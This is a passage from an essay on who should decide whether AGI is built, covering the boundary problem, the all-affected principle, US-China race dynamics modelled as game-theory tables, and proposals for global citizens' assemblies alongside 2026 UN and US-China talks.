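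Lazar and Pascal want a publicly owned developer, which would have no investors to satisfy. A legislature could decide whether AGI should be among its goals. Public institutions can already build language models. In September 2025, for example, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, though it was much smaller than the frontier labs' models.

The main weakness of public ownership is that it gives control to the government, not necessarily to citizens. A president who wanted to win the race to AGI could order a public developer to go faster, and might find this easier than persuading a private company. Even if citizens persuaded the public developer not to build AGI, private labs could still build it.

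## Who counts as the public when the effects are worldwide

A citizens' veto or a publicly owned developer would give control, at best, to the people of one country. If Americans voted on whether to build AGI, for example, people in Brazil would have no vote. If Americans chose to build it, Brazilians could lose their jobs to it or die in a catastrophe it caused. If Americans chose not to, Brazilians might go without medicines that AGI would have discovered.

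### The boundary problem

A group has to know who may vote before it can hold a vote, so it can't decide who may vote by voting. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Irish independence shows how much can depend on who counts as the public. In the 1918 general election, candidates who wanted Ireland to leave the United Kingdom won most of the Irish seats. Unionists won most of the seats in the north-east of the island, and most of the members elected across the United Kingdom opposed independence. Another vote could not have settled which of these three majorities should decide.

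American voters currently have more influence over AGI than voters in other countries because most of the frontier labs are in the United States. But the labs' location is not a reason for Americans to decide for everybody.

### Affected by a decision or bound by it

In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued for the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in a decision if it affects their interests. He thought we accept national borders as a rough guide to who should vote together only because people who live near one another usually share interests.

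The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any option might affect, and he accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Since that is impractical, he also considered second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. Compensation might work for people who lose their jobs to AGI, but it could not make up for human extinction.

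In 1974, Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

A rival view, often called the all-subjected principle, holds that only people bound by a decision should have a say in it. On this view, Americans should help make American law because they must obey it. Brazilians harmed by that law can complain and ask for compensation, like people living downstream of a factory, but they don't get a vote because the law doesn't bind them.

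On this view, a country that lets a lab build AGI needs to ask only its own citizens, because it gives no orders to foreigners, but a worldwide ban would bind everyone, so everyone would need a say in it. The principle therefore requires a much larger public to stop AGI than to build it, even if building it is more dangerous. Its defenders could reply that AGI might end up making or enforcing rules for people everywhere, as Lazar and Pascal fear it would within a democracy. Foreigners would then be subject to those rules, and by then a vote might come too late.

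The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, is probably too broad for most decisions, but it suits AGI unusually well. Nozick's counterexample is a woman choosing among suitors, who are affected by her choice but have no right to vote on it. Those suitors can marry someone else, whereas nobody could avoid the effects of AGI by moving away. The woman also has a special right to decide about her own life, and a lab has no comparable right over other people's lives.

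The principle also covers people who haven't been born. They can't vote, so somebody would have to speak for them, as a commissioner for future generations has done in Wales since 2016. In the Japanese town of Yahaba in 2015, organisers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060, and these groups tended to propose more ambitious plans. But someone speaking for future people on AGI might not know which side to take, since those people would benefit both from its discoveries and from humanity's survival. Perhaps the safest assumption is that they would want to make some of the choice themselves. A ban would leave them more able to do so, since they could repeal it but might not be able to undo AGI.

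### If one country holds back

If a country voted not to build AGI, its rivals could still build it, so its citizens would face much the same dangers and would also depend on whoever finished first. On this view, a national vote can't decide whether AGI will exist, only who will control it. Landemore and Tang describe "If we slow down, China wins" as the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding regulation.

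Amodei accepts part of the argument. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he thinks labs in democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China, and that a wider lead would leave more room for caution. But a wider lead would also put China further behind, which could make its government less willing to slow down.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that a permanent ban in one country would keep its people safe. It is weaker against a short pause by a country well ahead of its rivals. It is also not a reason to leave the public out of the decision, because voters can take China into account just as well as a chief executive can.

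### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The strength of the objection depends on what each country would do if it trusted the other. Suppose the United States and China can each either pace their development of AI or race. In the tables, each country rates the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with America's rating listed first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to race while the other holds back:

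| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although each would have got 3 if they had paced together.

In a stag hunt, each country most wants both to pace:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
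| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither side has a reason to race if it expects the other to move at a measured pace, but both will race if each expects the other to. Either outcome can last, so the result depends on whether the two sides trust each other.

Landemore and Tang compare both the race between governments and the race among American labs to a stag hunt, because they think even the leader would do better in a joint slowdown than with a brief lead that could end in disaster. If they are right, each competitor needs only assurance that the others are slowing down to do the same. Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if everyone else paused is consistent with this view.

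But a country that intends to race would also promise to pace, because it does better if the other country paces (3 rather than 2 in the second table). The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises in games like this one are therefore poor evidence of what people will do. This supports Landemore and Tang's view that assurance requires verification.

Even in a stag hunt, players may need to be very confident that the others will cooperate. If we treat the ratings as amounts, the United States should pace when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do so. If pacing alone would be disastrous, and rated −7 instead of 1, the United States would have to be more than 90% sure. This confidence is harder to reach with more players. If a lab had six rivals and thought each was 90% likely to keep an agreement, independently of the others, it would put the chance of all six keeping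 it at only 53%.

Landemore and Tang's claim would be false if even one of the two governments preferred leading alone to slowing down together. That government would race whatever its rival did, and the rival would race in response. Verification would then not help, because an American president with proof that China had slowed down would see a chance to pull ahead. A leader might prefer to lead alone because he thought AGI was easy to control or expected the lead to be permanent. Trump's remarks about winning fit the first table better than the second, so the governments may be in a prisoner's dilemma while their labs are in a stag hunt.

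Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a country that raced alone lost 2 points in trade, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2, and it would do better to pace as long as the other country did. Players who meet repeatedly can also punish cheating in the next round, but that threat is weak if winning one round gives a permanent advantage. Both methods require somebody who can detect cheating, and penalties also require somebody strong enough to impose them.

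### A global assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang see Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators as a welcome start on verification. But they think evaluators who are engaged by the labs and use the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments, to serve as a witness all sides can believe.

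The members would presumably be chosen by lot, a method Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already recommended for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023). This can be done worldwide, as it was for a global assembly on climate in 2021. Organisers drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local groups recruited people near each one, and a second draw produced 100 members who were roughly representative of the world's population.

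An assembly of 100 that matched today's world population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. That is fair if people count equally, but an American president would probably ask why 96 foreigners should decide how fast American companies move. One answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but this is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks governments owe their duties mainly to their own citizens.

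The assembly would consider the pace of frontier AI, and its influence would come from trust rather than coercion. One of its two jobs would be to judge what pace and what risks humanity should accept, which a random group of people is well suited to do. The other would be to act as a witness. The group is less obviously suited to this, since its members couldn't inspect a model themselves and would have to rely on the evaluators. The members' independence would help only if the evaluators reported to them and not to the labs. Beijing and Washington would probably also want their own experts among the inspectors, as governments do when they verify arms treaties.

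### Landemore's faster plan

A month before that essay, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a way to consult the world in stages. She would prefer several years of discussion in person, but fears there may not be time. Her plan has three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. AI models combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, showing where regions disagree.
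2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

The companies could reach enough people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. One question Landemore proposes is what people want the technology to do for them, "if anything". This wording would let people answer "nothing", an option the companies' own consultations have not offered.

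She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that a text drawn from their answers would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. But those generations could do so because they had gained the vote and the constitutions were still in force. If labs built AGI on the authority of the first draft, it might no longer be in force by the time the people it left out could amend it.

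Landemore also acknowledges that the models doing the drafting are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Using several models might expose some of the bias, but a few labs would still control all of them.

The first tier would also miss most people in mainland China, because OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots there. This matters for the race between governments, since China is one of the two countries whose trust the first tier most needs. Chinese companies could ask their users the same questions, but those users might be careful about what they told the companies.

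### What exists so far

Campaigners have been setting up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, and in early 2024 Landemore urged the World Economic Forum to back the plan. A year later Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that the assembly was still being set up and would focus at first on climate change rather than AI.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,000 people from 170 countries took part (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Every government had an equal seat (EIN Presswire (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*). This is fairer than leaving everything to two governments, but it represents states equally regardless of population, so Tuvalu's 10,000 or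 so inhabitants had as many seats as India's 1.4 billion.

Governments may also have different priorities from everyone else. In the written submissions before the meeting, they were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they don't measure world opinion, but they are a reason not to assume a government's delegate speaks for its people.

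*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance. The call commits nobody to anything specific. Participants apparently did not treat whether to build AGI as an open question. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar said that the risks were "very real" but that governments should not "stop the innovation". The UN also announced a commission on the uses of AI, whose members included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports complaints that the commission included nobody from civil society.

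The Citizens' Track, a coalition of research and civic groups that includes the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants ordinary people to have a place in international meetings on AI. Its white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks organisers to create "docking points", places on the agenda where officials must hear and consider the conclusions of citizens' assemblies around the world. This would give people input but not control over the decisions. By September the coalition was designing a toolkit for local assemblies on AI, according to Citizens' Track on AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a looser design than a single world assembly, in which local organisers follow a common framework and a global report combines their findings.

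The governments with the most influence over AGI have mostly talked to each other. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology SI and the Chinese call it AI.

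By mid-November the channel wasn't yet working, and officials still contacted one another directly. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration to protect their AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to "exclusive groupings". The channel's purpose is also unclear. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash.

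When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. A hotline and an unwritten promise provide some assurance against an accidental war, but they don't let either government check how fast the other is developing AI, which is the assurance a stag hunt requires.

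### Objections to a world public

A global assembly could not enforce its decisions. Landemore accepts this and compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to face penalties, such as losing access to joint safety research or to chips. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used similar pressure by restricting trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out. The United States supported that treaty, but in Shenzhen Trump said that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Because the United States is the country best able to withhold advanced chips, the penalties would probably have to wait for a different president.

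People from unfree states might be afraid to disagree with their governments, or their governments might choose who takes part. A secret ballot would protect their votes, but not what they said in discussion. Organisers could also recruit without official help or let people take part anonymously. None of this would be fully reliable, but leaving these people out would be worse, since one person in six lives in China alone, and an assembly without them could hardly act as a witness for Beijing. Their governments already speak for them in the UN's dialogue.

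Assembly members would also start with very unequal knowledge. About 2.2 billion people are offline, and most of the experts who could brief an assembly come from the countries that are building AI. Organisers could pay for experts from other regions and allow several months for learning, as Cambridge did for its review board. A farmer who has never used a chatbot may need longer to understand what AGI is, but she can say as well as an engineer how much danger she would accept for her children.

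A global assembly would be slow, and Amodei feared in September that swarms of AI agents could become far more dangerous within a year. One response is to use Landemore's tiers, which would produce a rough draft before the slower work finished. Another is Xiyue's suggestion that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance. Both depend on somebody starting soon. Anthropic plans to begin the main training of its next model in January, while governments will hold their second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*.
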